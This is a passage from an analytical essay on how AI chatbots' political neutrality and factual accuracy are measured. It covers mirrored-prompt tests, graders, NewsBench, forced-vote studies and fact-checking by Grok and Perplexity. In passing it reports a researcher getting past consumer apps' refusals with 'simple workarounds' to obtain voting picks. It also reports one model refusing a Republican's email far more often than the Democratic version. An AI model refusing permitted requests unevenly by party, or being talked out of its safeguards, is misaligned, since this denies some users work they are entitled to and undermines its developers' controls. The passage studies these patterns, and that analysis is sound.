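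DeVerna and colleagues then examined the sources cited by two search versions of GPT-4o, because Google's models had cited almost none. NewsGuard rated nearly 99% of the sources generally credible, according to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. The sources still leaned left overall, even when PolitiFact, the most cited, was excluded. This measure of lean is based on whether Democrats or Republicans shared links to a site on Twitter between 2011 and 2022, so it describes the site's audience rather than the content of its articles.

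A larger study of ordinary use, *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025), found a similar pattern. It analysed 366,000 citations from conversations in which people compared AI search tools. About 9% of the citations were to news outlets. Most of those outlets had politically mixed audiences, but among the rest, outlets with left-leaning audiences far outnumbered those with right-leaning ones.

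| Company | Outlets with left-leaning audiences | Outlets with right-leaning audiences | High-quality outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.5% | 0.3% | 96.2% |
| Google | 26.3% | 0.8% | 92.2% |
| Perplexity | 23.6% | 1.2% | 89.7% |

A conservative critic can read these figures as evidence of bias in the models or their search software. High credibility ratings do not rule this out, because a credible outlet can still choose its facts selectively. If nearly all the pages a chatbot retrieves come from outlets that conservatives seldom share, it may miss facts that conservative reporters thought important. The ratings also come from journalists, so a critic who distrusts the profession will not accept them as independent evidence.

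Alternatively, the skew may come from the supply of reliable sources. If outlets rated as highly reliable tend to have left-leaning audiences, a system that selects only for reliability will favour those outlets even if it has no political preference. Forcing it to cite both sides equally could then make its answers less accurate. An audience's politics also reveals little about a particular article, since a plain report of what a police chief said contains the same facts whoever shares it.

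DeVerna and colleagues leave both possibilities open, and Yang could not identify the cause from outside the systems. The skew can also run in the opposite direction. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) describes an Icelandic service whose web search favoured outlets with right-leaning audiences, which received 57% of the 153 references to outlets covered by a national media survey.

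A researcher could separate the two readings by collecting everything that equally credible outlets had published about an event before the chatbot answered. If the chatbot passed over right-leaning reports that were as relevant and well sourced as the ones it cited, its selection would be slanted. If there were few such reports, the skew would come mainly from what had been published. Either way, the researcher would have to check whether the omitted reports contained facts that the answer lacked.

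## What existing neutrality tests measure and leave out

Companies, academics and journalists have tested chatbots for political slant. Most of their tests ask about long-running policy disputes, such as abortion or taxes on the wealthy, and score how balanced the answers are. A chatbot could score very well on such a test and still get a disputed fact in breaking news wrong, such as which way a car was moving.

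### Comparing answers to mirrored requests

Anthropic's test from November 2025 used mirrored pairs of prompts. One prompt might ask for the case for the Democrats' health policy, and its partner for the case for the Republicans'. The test had 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics and nine types of task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers for even-handedness and recorded whether each answer acknowledged the other side, for example in a sentence with "however", and whether the model refused.

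Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Opus 4.1 acknowledged the other side in 46% of its answers, Sonnet 4.5 in 35%, Grok 4 in 34% and Llama 4 in 31%. Refusal rates ranged from almost zero for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4.

The comparison between companies is uneven because Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without any. GPT-5's 89% may therefore be weak evidence about ChatGPT, which has a system prompt.

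Claude was also grading its own answers, so Anthropic tried other graders on a sample. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on the even-handedness of 92% of pairs, and with Opus 4.1 on 94%. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the Claude and GPT-5 graders differed most over Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. The high agreement makes it less likely that Claude favoured itself, but the graders could still be wrong about the same pairs.

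The larger limitation is that the grader compares the two answers with each other, not with the facts, and none of the three measures scores accuracy. Suppose a recording of the hypothetical shooting has come out and shows the car turning away. One user asks for the evidence that the car was heading for the officer, and another asks for the evidence that it was turning away. Two equally strong answers would score high for even-handedness, even though the first would have to exaggerate its evidence to be as strong as the second.

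In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 had scored 99% for even-handedness, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), by the machine-run website The Stochastic Parrot. The website checked five Anthropic pages and found no mention of how many prompt pairs were used, what graded them or the margin of error. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether the rise from about 95% came from better models, different prompts or a more lenient grader. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes the model as only slightly more even-handed than its predecessor, Opus 5.

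The Stochastic Parrot then ran 36 mirrored pairs of its own. Two graders from outside Anthropic passed Sonnet 5.5 on 35 and 36 of them, and Haiku 5.5 on 34 and 35. These results are consistent with a score of 99%, but also with a noticeably lower one, because the margins of error on so few pairs extend down to 82%. Repeating one request showed a clearer asymmetry in OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which declined to write a Republican's email to a neighbour 7 times out of 10 and the Democratic version once.

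Claude's users also seldom ask for the kind of writing much of the test requires. Four of the seven kinds of task Anthropic lists call for an argument, an essay, a story or a joke. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that, in a week's sample of 250,000 conversations, about 5.75% of those in the United States touched on politics or social issues, and its examples are mostly of people looking for information. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the share was about 10% on Election Day, and that most people asking about the election again wanted information. Getting correct information matters more to these users than whether Claude would write an equally good essay for the other party.

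### Scoring one answer at a time

OpenAI grades each answer separately in the test described in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). The test has about 500 prompts, with five questions on each of 100 topics, and their wording ranges from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, for example, the charged liberal question condemns "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one describes an invasion.

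GPT-5 thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, grades each answer for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view in political terms
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side more fully where several legitimate views exist
- refusing a political question without a valid reason

Scores run from 0 for no bias to 1 for severe bias. The grader is strict, and even the reference answers OpenAI prepared as examples of objectivity scored above zero. OpenAI reports worst-case scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and says that the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The score reflects both how often bias occurs and how severe it is, so a 30% lower score does not mean 30% fewer biased answers. Most of the bias appeared in answers to charged prompts, and charged liberal prompts reduced objectivity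 more than charged conservative ones.

OpenAI also applied the grader to real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all responses showed any sign of political bias. That total includes answers on nonpolitical topics such as recipes and homework. If one response in a hundred were political, 0.01% of all responses would equal 1% of political responses.

A grader looking for these five faults could miss a false statement about a shooting. The definition of the first fault exempts factual disagreement, which sensibly lets a model correct a loaded premise without losing points. But a model could also reject a true premise, as ChatGPT did when it denied the capture of Nicolás Maduro, and none of the five faults covers that error if the language is calm and respectful.

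OpenAI left web search out of the test because separate systems handle retrieval and the choice of sources, and excluding them helps isolate the model's own habits. For a contested breaking event, however, nearly everything the model can report comes from those systems. In *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) traced what five models searched for, found and cited when asked about the 2026 Senate races. They describe Grok as favoring The New York Times and Claude as relying on Wikipedia. Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* describes a separate search test, which uses more than 600 prompts about the midterms to check whether a question makes Claude search at all, though errors can also occur after the search begins.

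### Asking people what they approve of

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* replaces the automated grader with people who disagree about the issue. Its standard of neutrality, maximum equal approval, is based on two scores between 0 and 1. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, *s*₁(*x*, *y*) is how much one side approves of the answer, and *s*₂(*x*, *y*) is how much the other side does.

The first step is to discard any answer that another answer beats, meaning that one side likes the other answer more and the opposing side likes it at least as much. The answers that survive form the Pareto frontier, *P*(*x*). The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the two scores:

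MEA(*x*) = arg min |*s*₁(*x*, *y*) − *s*₂(*x*, *y*)|, over all *y* in *P*(*x*)

The researchers took 200 prompts on 20 American policy issues from Reddit posts and collected 1,600 answers. Five models answered normally, and GPT also wrote answers from each side's point of view and a "balanced" answer with a short paragraph for each side. The 7,434 participants stated their own positions on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model wrote it. The table shows average approval across the 20 issues.

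| Answer | Approval from the more conservative side | Approval from the more liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

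Grok's default answers show why the frontier is necessary. The gap between the two sides was as small for these answers as for the balanced answers, but both sides liked them less. If only the gap between the sides counted, an answer that everyone disliked equally would be perfectly neutral.

The balanced answer came closest to the standard on 60% of the issues, four times as often as any other kind. On average, people's approval of it was less than 10% lower than their approval of an answer that took their own side. The drop was larger on some issues, such as abortion, where conservatives' approval fell by 26%. One participant objected to a balanced answer about school vouchers, saying the issue did not have two sides.

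The study deliberately excludes purely factual disputes. It covers whether people favour carbon taxes, for example, but not whether the climate is changing. That is the right choice for this method, because people's approval of an answer doesn't establish that it is true. If the recording shows the car turning away, the officer's supporters may dislike a plain statement of that, and the answer with the highest equal approval from both sides might be vague.

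The researchers suggest that having to satisfy opponents might encourage accuracy in factual disputes, but they have not tested this. The idea is plausible when the evidence is public, because each side will look for errors that hurt it, but on the first evening after a shooting neither side can check the facts.

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall measured how slanted AI answers seemed to people. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, and more than 10,000 Americans rated the answers, according to Stanford's business school. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats perceived nearly all the models as leaning left. Republicans saw a slant in models from all eight companies, and Democrats in models from seven. Raters judged Grok the most left-wing of all, according to *AI's Political Architecture*, by one of the three researchers.

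Democrats also noticed a left-leaning tone, which is strong evidence that it was there. But the raters judged how an answer came across, and a true statement can seem partisan when it suits one party.

### Very short answers and forced votes

Two tests in 2026 left the models less room to give balanced answers. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reports a Washington Post test that used more than two dozen questions from the perceived-slant study but limited each answer to 30 words. A reporter marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both.

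OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but its left-leaning answers still outnumbered them. Even Arya, which the right-wing site Gab advertises as built on conservative principles, gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. Gemini presented both sides in 93% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

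OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings, and Google said it could not reproduce Gemini's few one-sided answers. Anthropic objected that the test did not reflect how people use Claude, which normally has more space for context. The word limit can't fully explain the one-sided answers, because Gemini fitted both sides into 30 words. Chance can't either, since the Post asked every question five times and found similar leanings. But the Post tested the models through the developer interface with its own system prompt, so the companies' consumer products may well behave differently.

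The scoring also treats every question as having two sides worth presenting. Gemini offered both sides even on whether the United States should conquer new territory for its resources. No other model offered an argument for conquest, and many people would consider the others' answers better.

Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, went further and demanded a vote. In October 2026 it asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in each of 479 midterm races, telling them to name one candidate and not to hedge. Both could search the web. News reports gave the result as 97% Democrats for GPT and 92% Republicans for Grok. Those percentages leave out refusals, which 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, took from Convovo's published data along with the other counts:

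| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Refused | 313 | 375 |
| Other (the remainder) | 13 | 24 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

With refusals included, GPT chose the Democrat in 75% of its answers and Grok the Republican in 66%. The split is still enormous.

The two models also searched differently. Grok's results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers, while GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). When Convovo turned off search and supplied the candidates' names and parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, and GPT did so in 43. In a sample of 30 of those races, GPT still picked the Democrat 24 times.

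Parikh concluded that GPT's preference comes from the trained model and Grok's from its searches. The conclusion about GPT is well supported, but the one about Grok is less certain because the follow-up changed both the search setting and the question. Every request to Grok also included about 1,240 tokens (word fragments) that Convovo had not written and could not read.

OpenAI replied that the test used a developer interface and a prompt that explicitly demanded a recommendation, and that ChatGPT declines to tell people how to vote. Both companies' consumer apps did refuse the question, though Parikh later used simple workarounds to get similar picks from them. Anthropic found that only about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude asked for such a recommendation, but later noted that people were much more likely to ask about obscure contests, such as judicial races.

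Forcing a model to vote can expose a preference that neutrality training usually hides, but it cannot show whether the model would favour Democrats or Republicans when describing what happened at a protest. Convovo's percentages also do not measure whether the models' stated reasons were true.

### Scoring facts and neutrality together

*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which Forum AI published in May, comes closest to testing how chatbots handle news. It put 3,135 prompts to four models with web search available. Nearly half of the prompts came from real online discussions, and experts or AI models wrote the rest. About a third of all prompts concern current events, and Forum AI replaces roughly 500 prompts a month. The models were told to answer accurately and concisely and to say when they were uncertain.

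Journalists, policy specialists and former government and intelligence officials helped to write the scoring standards. For neutrality, the standards depend on the type of prompt:

| Type of prompt | Published rule or principle |
|---|---|
| Directed, such as a request for one side's case | Carry out the request faithfully |
| Loaded, with a disputed or false assumption | Correct the premise without overcorrecting |
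| Normative, about what should happen | Balance the competing views |
| Factual or open-ended | Separate standards, which Forum AI has not described individually |

This improves on giving every answer the same test, because a one-sided essay is appropriate when someone requests one but not when the question is open. The experts also wanted to catch one-sided framing presented as nuance. A second set of rules, used to decide whether a failed answer leans left or right, covers omissions and unequal burdens of proof.

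Wilde and colleagues scored factual accuracy and the quality of cited sources separately:

| Model | Passed on neutrality | No false claims | Source quality (0–100) | Lean of one-sided failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.2% | 58.9% | 81.5 | 12.7 to 1 left |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 75.4% | 78.8 | 4.9 to 1 left |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 74.8% | 91.1% | 74.3 | 15.5 to 1 left |
| Grok 4.3 | 70.1% | 57.1% | 73.7 | 4.2 to 1 right |

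ChatGPT had the best record on facts but the strongest lean, while Claude cited the best sources but made false claims in 41% of its answers. Measuring sourcing and political balance is therefore a poor substitute for checking the facts. The last column covers only answers that failed on neutrality and leaned one way, so it does not show how common a lean was. For example, Claude's ratio is far higher than Gemini's, although the two failed on neutrality almost equally often.

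An answer fails on facts if it contains a single false claim, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. The judging model marked 4.30% of Claude's claims false and 3.62% of Grok's, yet slightly more of Grok's answers failed, probably because they averaged 19 claims and Claude's averaged 17. The judging model also rejects some claims that experts accept. If it wrongly rejected 1% of true claims, a fully accurate answer with 19 claims would fail about 17% of the time, and one with 11 claims about 10% of the time.

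Forum AI's automated judges include models from two of the companies under test. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 check the factual claims, so GPT-5.5, which had the best result, helped to mark its own answers. Claude Opus 4.6 judges neutrality. This doesn't prove favouritism, but a rerun with judges from other companies would be a cheap and useful check.

### How a premature ruling can pass

The rule for factual claims matters most for contested breaking events. Experts and the judging model mark a claim "false" only when clear evidence contradicts it. Otherwise they mark it "true", even if the matter is ambiguous or people legitimately disagree. They judge claims by the evidence available on the date of the answer, which is fair to a chatbot that was right at the time.

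Suppose one chatbot states flatly, on the first evening after the shooting, that the car was heading for the officer, and another states just as flatly that it was turning away. Because the accounts conflict and the recording is still unreleased, the NewsBench rule counts both claims as true, so both pass. But the claims can't both be right, and neither chatbot had enough evidence to rule.

The rule could still catch a false description of the evidence, such as "Video of the first shot shows the car heading for the officer" when no such video is public. The neutrality judge might also penalise a chatbot for accepting the police account without mentioning the witnesses. But the factuality score has no option for "not enough evidence". Forum AI asked the models to express uncertainty but published no score for how well they did so.

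Wilde and colleagues had a practical reason to simplify the labels, since even experts often disagreed about claims. On the final test sets, the experts' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.72 for neutrality but only 0.39 for factual claims. Experts disagreed about facts mostly because they differed on how strictly to apply the standard. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem, and the experts had to decide how many such statements would be enough to support it. A chatbot also has to decide how much evidence is enough when it answers questions about a shooting that same evening.

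Experts agree more about neutrality than about facts, probably because they followed a detailed flowchart for neutrality that settles many cases in advance. People who follow the same flowchart can agree closely even if it is wrong. Forum AI keeps the full flowcharts private, so outsiders can't trace a disputed verdict to the rule that produced it. Wilde and colleagues acknowledge that their rules are debatable and do not present them as the only or best definition of neutrality.

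Forum AI also keeps its test prompts private. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers could otherwise tune their models to the prompts. It argues that AI companies cannot credibly assess their own products, just as firms cannot audit their own accounts. The argument is sound, but Forum AI has a commercial interest in it because it builds the kind of independent evaluation it recommends. Outsiders must also place a good deal of trust in Forum AI, since both its rules and its prompts are private.

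Goldfarb and colleagues defend the use of experts by citing psychological research showing that expert intuition is reliable where people get regular feedback on their judgements. Fact-checkers sometimes get such feedback, for instance when the police release a recording. People who rate answers for neutrality never get comparable evidence that a rating was wrong.

### Why the results do not add up to one ranking

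Grok's results vary widely across tests. People rated it the most left-wing model in 2025. In the balanced-approval study the two sides approved of it almost equally, and in the Washington Post test it leaned left more often than right. Its failures on NewsBench leaned right, and when Convovo forced it to vote, it chose Republicans. OpenAI's models leaned left in all five tests. The tests used different versions of Grok, and they measured tone, approval, arguments, framing and votes. Since nobody ran them all on one version, it is impossible to tell how much of the variation comes from changes to Grok and how much from the choice of test.

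The following table compares what the tests score, leaving aside what a model may happen to do while taking them.

| Test | Facts | Recent events | Web search | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's paired prompts | No | No separate score | Not scored | Counts caveats, but not whether the evidence calls for them |
| Anthropic's search test | No | Questions about the midterms | Whether the model searches | No |
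| OpenAI's five faults | No | No separate score | Excluded | No |
| *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* | Excludes purely factual disputes | No separate score | Not scored | No |
| Perceived-slant ratings | No | No separate score | Not scored | No |
| Washington Post test | No | No separate score | Not scored | No |
| Convovo's forced votes | No | Current races | On in the main test, off in the follow-up | No, and the prompt forbids hedging |
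| NewsBench | Yes, but ambiguous claims count as true | About a third of prompts | Available, with a score for cited sources | Asks for uncertainty but publishes no score for it |

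## Why unequal verdicts do not prove a biased judge

Most neutrality tests leave out factual accuracy, so a critic may instead count how often a chatbot rules against each party. A chatbot that calls 42 of every 100 claims by one party false, but only 26 of every 100 by the other, may be biased. But a fair checker would produce the same counts if the first party made more false claims.

### Two checkers with the same totals

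Suppose parties A and B each make 100 factual claims, and 40 of A's are false but 20 of B's are. A fair checker flags 90% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones, whichever party made them. It therefore flags 36 false claims and 6 true ones from A, and 18 false claims and 8 true ones from B.

Now suppose parties A and B each make 30 false claims, and the checker is biased. It catches 27 of A's false claims but only 21 of B's. It also wrongly flags 15 of A's true claims but only 5 of B's.

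| | Fair checker, party A | Fair checker, party B | Biased checker, party A | Biased checker, party B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims made | 40 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| False claims flagged | 36 | 18 | 27 | 21 |
| True claims wrongly flagged | 6 | 8 | 15 | 5 |
| Total flagged | 42 | 26 | 42 | 26 |

Someone who saw only the totals could not tell the two checkers apart. Overall accuracy would barely help, because the biased checker is right about 82 of A's claims and 86 of B's.

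The biased checker catches more of A's false claims and wrongly flags more of A's true ones. A checker that requires less evidence to rule against A than against B would produce this pattern, even if nobody intended it.

### Three meanings of equal treatment

People who say that a checker should treat both parties equally can mean different things:

| Standard | Meaning | Fair checker | Biased checker |
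|---|---|---|---|
| Equal verdict rates | It flags the same share of each party's claims | No (42% and 26%) | No (42% and 26%) |
| Equal error rates | It misses the same share of each party's falsehoods and wrongly flags the same share of each party's truths | Yes (10% missed and 10% wrongly flagged for both) | No (10% and 30% missed, 21% and 7% wrongly flagged) |
| Equal precision | The same share of its flags are correct for each party | No (86% and 69%) | No (64% and 81%) |

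The fair checker meets only one of these standards, and B's supporters could reasonably complain about its precision, because 8 of its 26 flags on B's claims are wrong (31%), compared with 14% of its flags on A's. The checker is no harsher on B, but B makes more true claims that it can wrongly flag and fewer false ones for it to catch.

This conflict does not depend on the numbers chosen. Let *p* be the share of a party's claims that are false, *r* the share of falsehoods the checker catches and *f* the share of truths it wrongly flags. Then

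share of claims flagged = *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

precision = *rp* ÷ [*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)]

Suppose a checker flags the same share of false claims for both parties, and the same share of true claims, but one party makes a larger share of false claims. The checker will flag equal shares of the two parties' claims only if it flags true and false claims equally often, which makes it useless. The same share of its flags will be correct for each party only if it never flags a true claim.

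Forcing the fair checker to flag 42 claims from each party would make it less accurate. It would have to flag 16 more of B's claims, but it has missed only 2 of B's false claims, so at least 14 of the newly flagged claims would be true.

Equal error rates come closest to what most people mean by an unbiased judge, because they compare how the checker treats claims that are equally true or false. The comparison can still mislead if one party's false claims are harder to spot. It also requires knowing which claims are false without relying on the checker. If an auditor took the biased checker's 68 flags as the truth, a chatbot that copied them all would appear to make no errors against either party.

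### Grok and Perplexity as fact-checkers on X

Chatbots' verdicts on real claims do differ by party. For *@Grok Is This True?* (2026), Renault, Mosleh and Rand collected all 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests that X users made to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots and dealt mainly with politics, economics and current events.

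People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. In posts about the study, Rand said Republicans were 59% more likely to use Grok and Democrats were 16% more likely to use Perplexity. Users from both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans, which were about twice as likely to be the subject of a request. Both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate.

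Elon Musk's xAI makes Grok, so company hostility to conservatives is an unlikely explanation for its ratings. But Grok and Perplexity could share a slant from similar training text or web sources. The posts are also not a random sample. If users asked about only the most doubtful Republican posts but about Democratic posts of every kind, Republican posts would get worse ratings even if both parties' posts were equally accurate overall.

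When Grok and Perplexity rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one called the post true and the other called it false, and the remaining disagreements were milder. Two bots answering at random, with "true" 40% of the time, "false" 40% and "uncertain" 20%, would agree on 36% of posts and directly contradict each other on 32%. Grok and Perplexity agreed much more often than that and contradicted each other much less, but a user who switched from one to the other would still often have received a different rating.

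Renault and colleagues also compared the bots with professional fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, both significantly less than the 64.0% agreement among the fact-checkers themselves. Versions of Grok accessed through the developer interface did better, and Rand gives 64% for Grok 4.

The gap nearly disappeared in a larger sample. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites a September 2026 version of the study that used 188 posts. Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. The gap narrowed more from lower agreement among the fact-checkers than from higher agreement with Grok.

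These figures do not measure partisan bias, because a bot could agree with fact-checkers on most posts and still make most of its errors against one party. A sample of 100 is also too small to compare error rates between parties. If half the posts came from each party and half of each party's posts were true, each party would have 25 true posts. The biased checker in the example would wrongly flag about five of A's true posts and two of B's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

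The study also included a survey experiment with 1,592 people in the United States. Reading the bots' fact-checks meaningfully changed the accuracy of people's beliefs, by about as much as professional fact-checks did in earlier research. Republicans and Democrats responded differently when the researchers disclosed that a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they disclosed that it came from Perplexity. People's reactions to a verdict therefore depend partly on which bot they think gave it, so those reactions are weak evidence of whether the verdict was fair.

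### Whether fact-checkers are a fair standard

Agreement with fact-checkers is a good measure only if fact-checkers are a good standard. In *Fact-Checking the Fact-Checking Industry*, the free-market think tank R Street accuses them of picking claims by the other political side and leaving their own side mostly alone. Its evidence includes a 2013 study of how PolitiFact rated Republicans.

A count of published ratings has the same weakness as the totals of 42 and 26, and it also depends on which claims the fact-checker chose to examine. Suppose two parties, A and B, each make 1,000 claims, 100 of them false. A fact-checker examines A's 50 most suspicious claims and finds that 40 are false, then examines 50 of B's claims chosen for their importance and finds that 10 are false. Every verdict is correct, but the published record makes A look four times as dishonest as B.

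Fact-checkers do not choose claims at random. Wack and Warren found that only 8% of about 116,000 verdicts from 39 fact-checking organisations were "true". They also sampled posts that X users had asked Grok about in January and February 2026. Among the posts that Grok rated true or false, it rated 51.4% true. This difference does not necessarily mean that Grok is more lenient, because it answers whatever users ask. Wisconsin Watch, a news organisation that answers readers' questions with a yes or no, rated 73.7% of the claims it checked as true.

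How claims are selected matters less in a test of chatbots, because a correctly judged claim is a valid test question no matter how someone chose it. But a test of equal error rates also needs true claims, to measure how often chatbots wrongly reject them, and NewsGuard's audits use only false ones.

In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, Uscinski and Butler (2013) criticise fact-checkers for treating a statement containing several facts, such as "the driver drove at the officer", as a single fact, and for rating predictions about events that have not happened. They think these habits wrongly assume that people cannot have a genuine political debate about facts.

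Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replies that their own sample was poor. It included organisations that did not check facts regularly or consistently, so in her view it repeated the selection problem they complained about. According to Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), Amazeen also compared fact-checkers' verdicts on political advertisements from the 2008 and 2012 presidential elections and found them consistent, although research on the question overall has produced conflicting results.

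Uscinski (2015) argues in a rejoinder, *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, that shared political bias could explain agreement among fact-checkers as easily as shared access to the truth. If most fact-checkers have similar politics, their agreement is indeed weaker evidence than it looks. Agreement therefore can't prove that their verdicts are accurate, but this doesn't show that the verdicts are wrong.

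Uscinski's complaints are strongest for predictions and disputed causes, such as whether a policy reduced crime. They apply much less to a claim about the car's path, which a clear recording could settle. They also matter for older results in this field, such as those of DeVerna and colleagues, who relied on PolitiFact alone. Stanford warns that those findings may not apply to other fact-checkers.

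### Standards that include both parties

One way to answer the charge of shared bias is to have people from both parties make the judgement. *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) describes a study of 9,000 Twitter users. Before the 2020 election, half had posted a hashtag supporting Donald Trump and half had posted one supporting Joe Biden. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group, a ratio of about 4.4 to 1.

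The researchers then measured how reliable the users' news sources were. Eight professional fact-checkers rated 60 news sites, and so did politically balanced groups of ordinary people. By either set of ratings, the Trump supporters had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. A neutral rule against misinformation could therefore have led to many more suspensions of Trump supporters. The researchers do not rule out bias by Twitter. One of them, Rand, said the same reasoning would apply if liberals had shared more misinformation.

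Reason, a libertarian magazine, accepted that the study casts doubt on JD Vance's view that such disparities result from political bias. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, a study of seven social media platforms, also reports a very high correlation between balanced groups' ratings of news sites and professionals' ratings.

These ratings are good evidence that fact-checkers' politics do not explain the whole gap, but the ratings have limits. An unreliable site can publish a true story, so its rating does not show whether a particular claim is true. Ordinary people may also judge a site by a reputation that journalists helped to create. And a balanced group cancels out partisan bias only if the biases on each side are about equally strong.

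Community Notes come closer to rulings on individual claims. X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, examined notes written between January 2023 and June 2024. Republicans wrote 60% of the posts on which users proposed notes. They wrote 70% of the posts whose notes were rated helpful, 2.3 times as many as Democrats.

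Requiring agreement across political lines widened the gap between the parties, but it should have narrowed the gap if Democratic volunteers were simply attacking their opponents. Greater Republican numbers on X don't explain the gap either, since Democrats wrote more of the posts in a random sample. It is therefore plausible that Republicans posted more misleading claims on X. Even if they did, any particular chatbot could still be biased.

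Community Notes are also an incomplete standard for chatbots:

- **They cover only one kind of verdict.** X does not display notes that call a post accurate, even when users rate them helpful. Volunteers wrote 2,981 such notes on the posts in Wack and Warren's sample, and X displayed none of them. The displayed notes therefore can't show how often a chatbot wrongly flags a true post.
- **"Misleading" does not always mean "false".** Grok and Perplexity rated as true 21% to 28% of the posts that Community Notes had judged misleading, according to Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* Some of those may not be errors. Wack and Warren had Claude classify 171 displayed notes on posts that Grok had called true, and 37% of the notes did not dispute the main claim. They objected to the framing, for example, or added missing context.
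- **They arrive late.** Grok's median reply took 59 seconds. The median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after somebody first asked Grok about the post, which on the evening of a shooting would often be too late.

Community Notes are also becoming less independent of AI. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, reports that AI programs' share of helpful notes rose from 11% in December 2025 to about 18% in early January 2026. It also cites research by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who found that people wrote and rated fewer notes after Grok's launch than expected from earlier trends. If this continues, comparing a chatbot with Community Notes will increasingly mean comparing one AI system with another.

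### Rival national authorities on fact

Balancing two American parties does not help when governments disagree about who may decide what is true. *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order* (Asmolov, 2026) describes state-backed projects that use the language of fact-checking to support official accounts. Russia sponsors a Global Fact-Checking Network, and its War on Fakes project dismisses opposing accounts of the war in Ukraine as manipulation.

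People can also use a correct verdict to support a false conclusion. Fact-checkers linked to the Iranian government pointed out that someone had used AI to alter pictures of protests, then presented this as evidence that the protests were staged. Altered pictures are unreliable, but they don't prove that a protest was staged, because people can alter pictures of real protests too.

Asmolov uses "epistemic sovereignty" to mean the authority to decide what counts as knowledge within a political community. He expects more governments to seek it by building their own AI models. Russian models already censor subjects related to the war in Ukraine, and China's DeepSeek avoids sensitive Chinese politics. Even democracies could build different assumptions into their models, so national systems could give incompatible verdicts on the same event. Each system could score well if it were graded against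 answers from its own country's fact-checkers.

Asmolov suggests that AI systems stop acting as arbiters of truth and instead give layered answers that separate verified facts from contested interpretations and from the assumptions behind them. He does not regard all claims as equally valid, and he acknowledges that this approach is largely untested.

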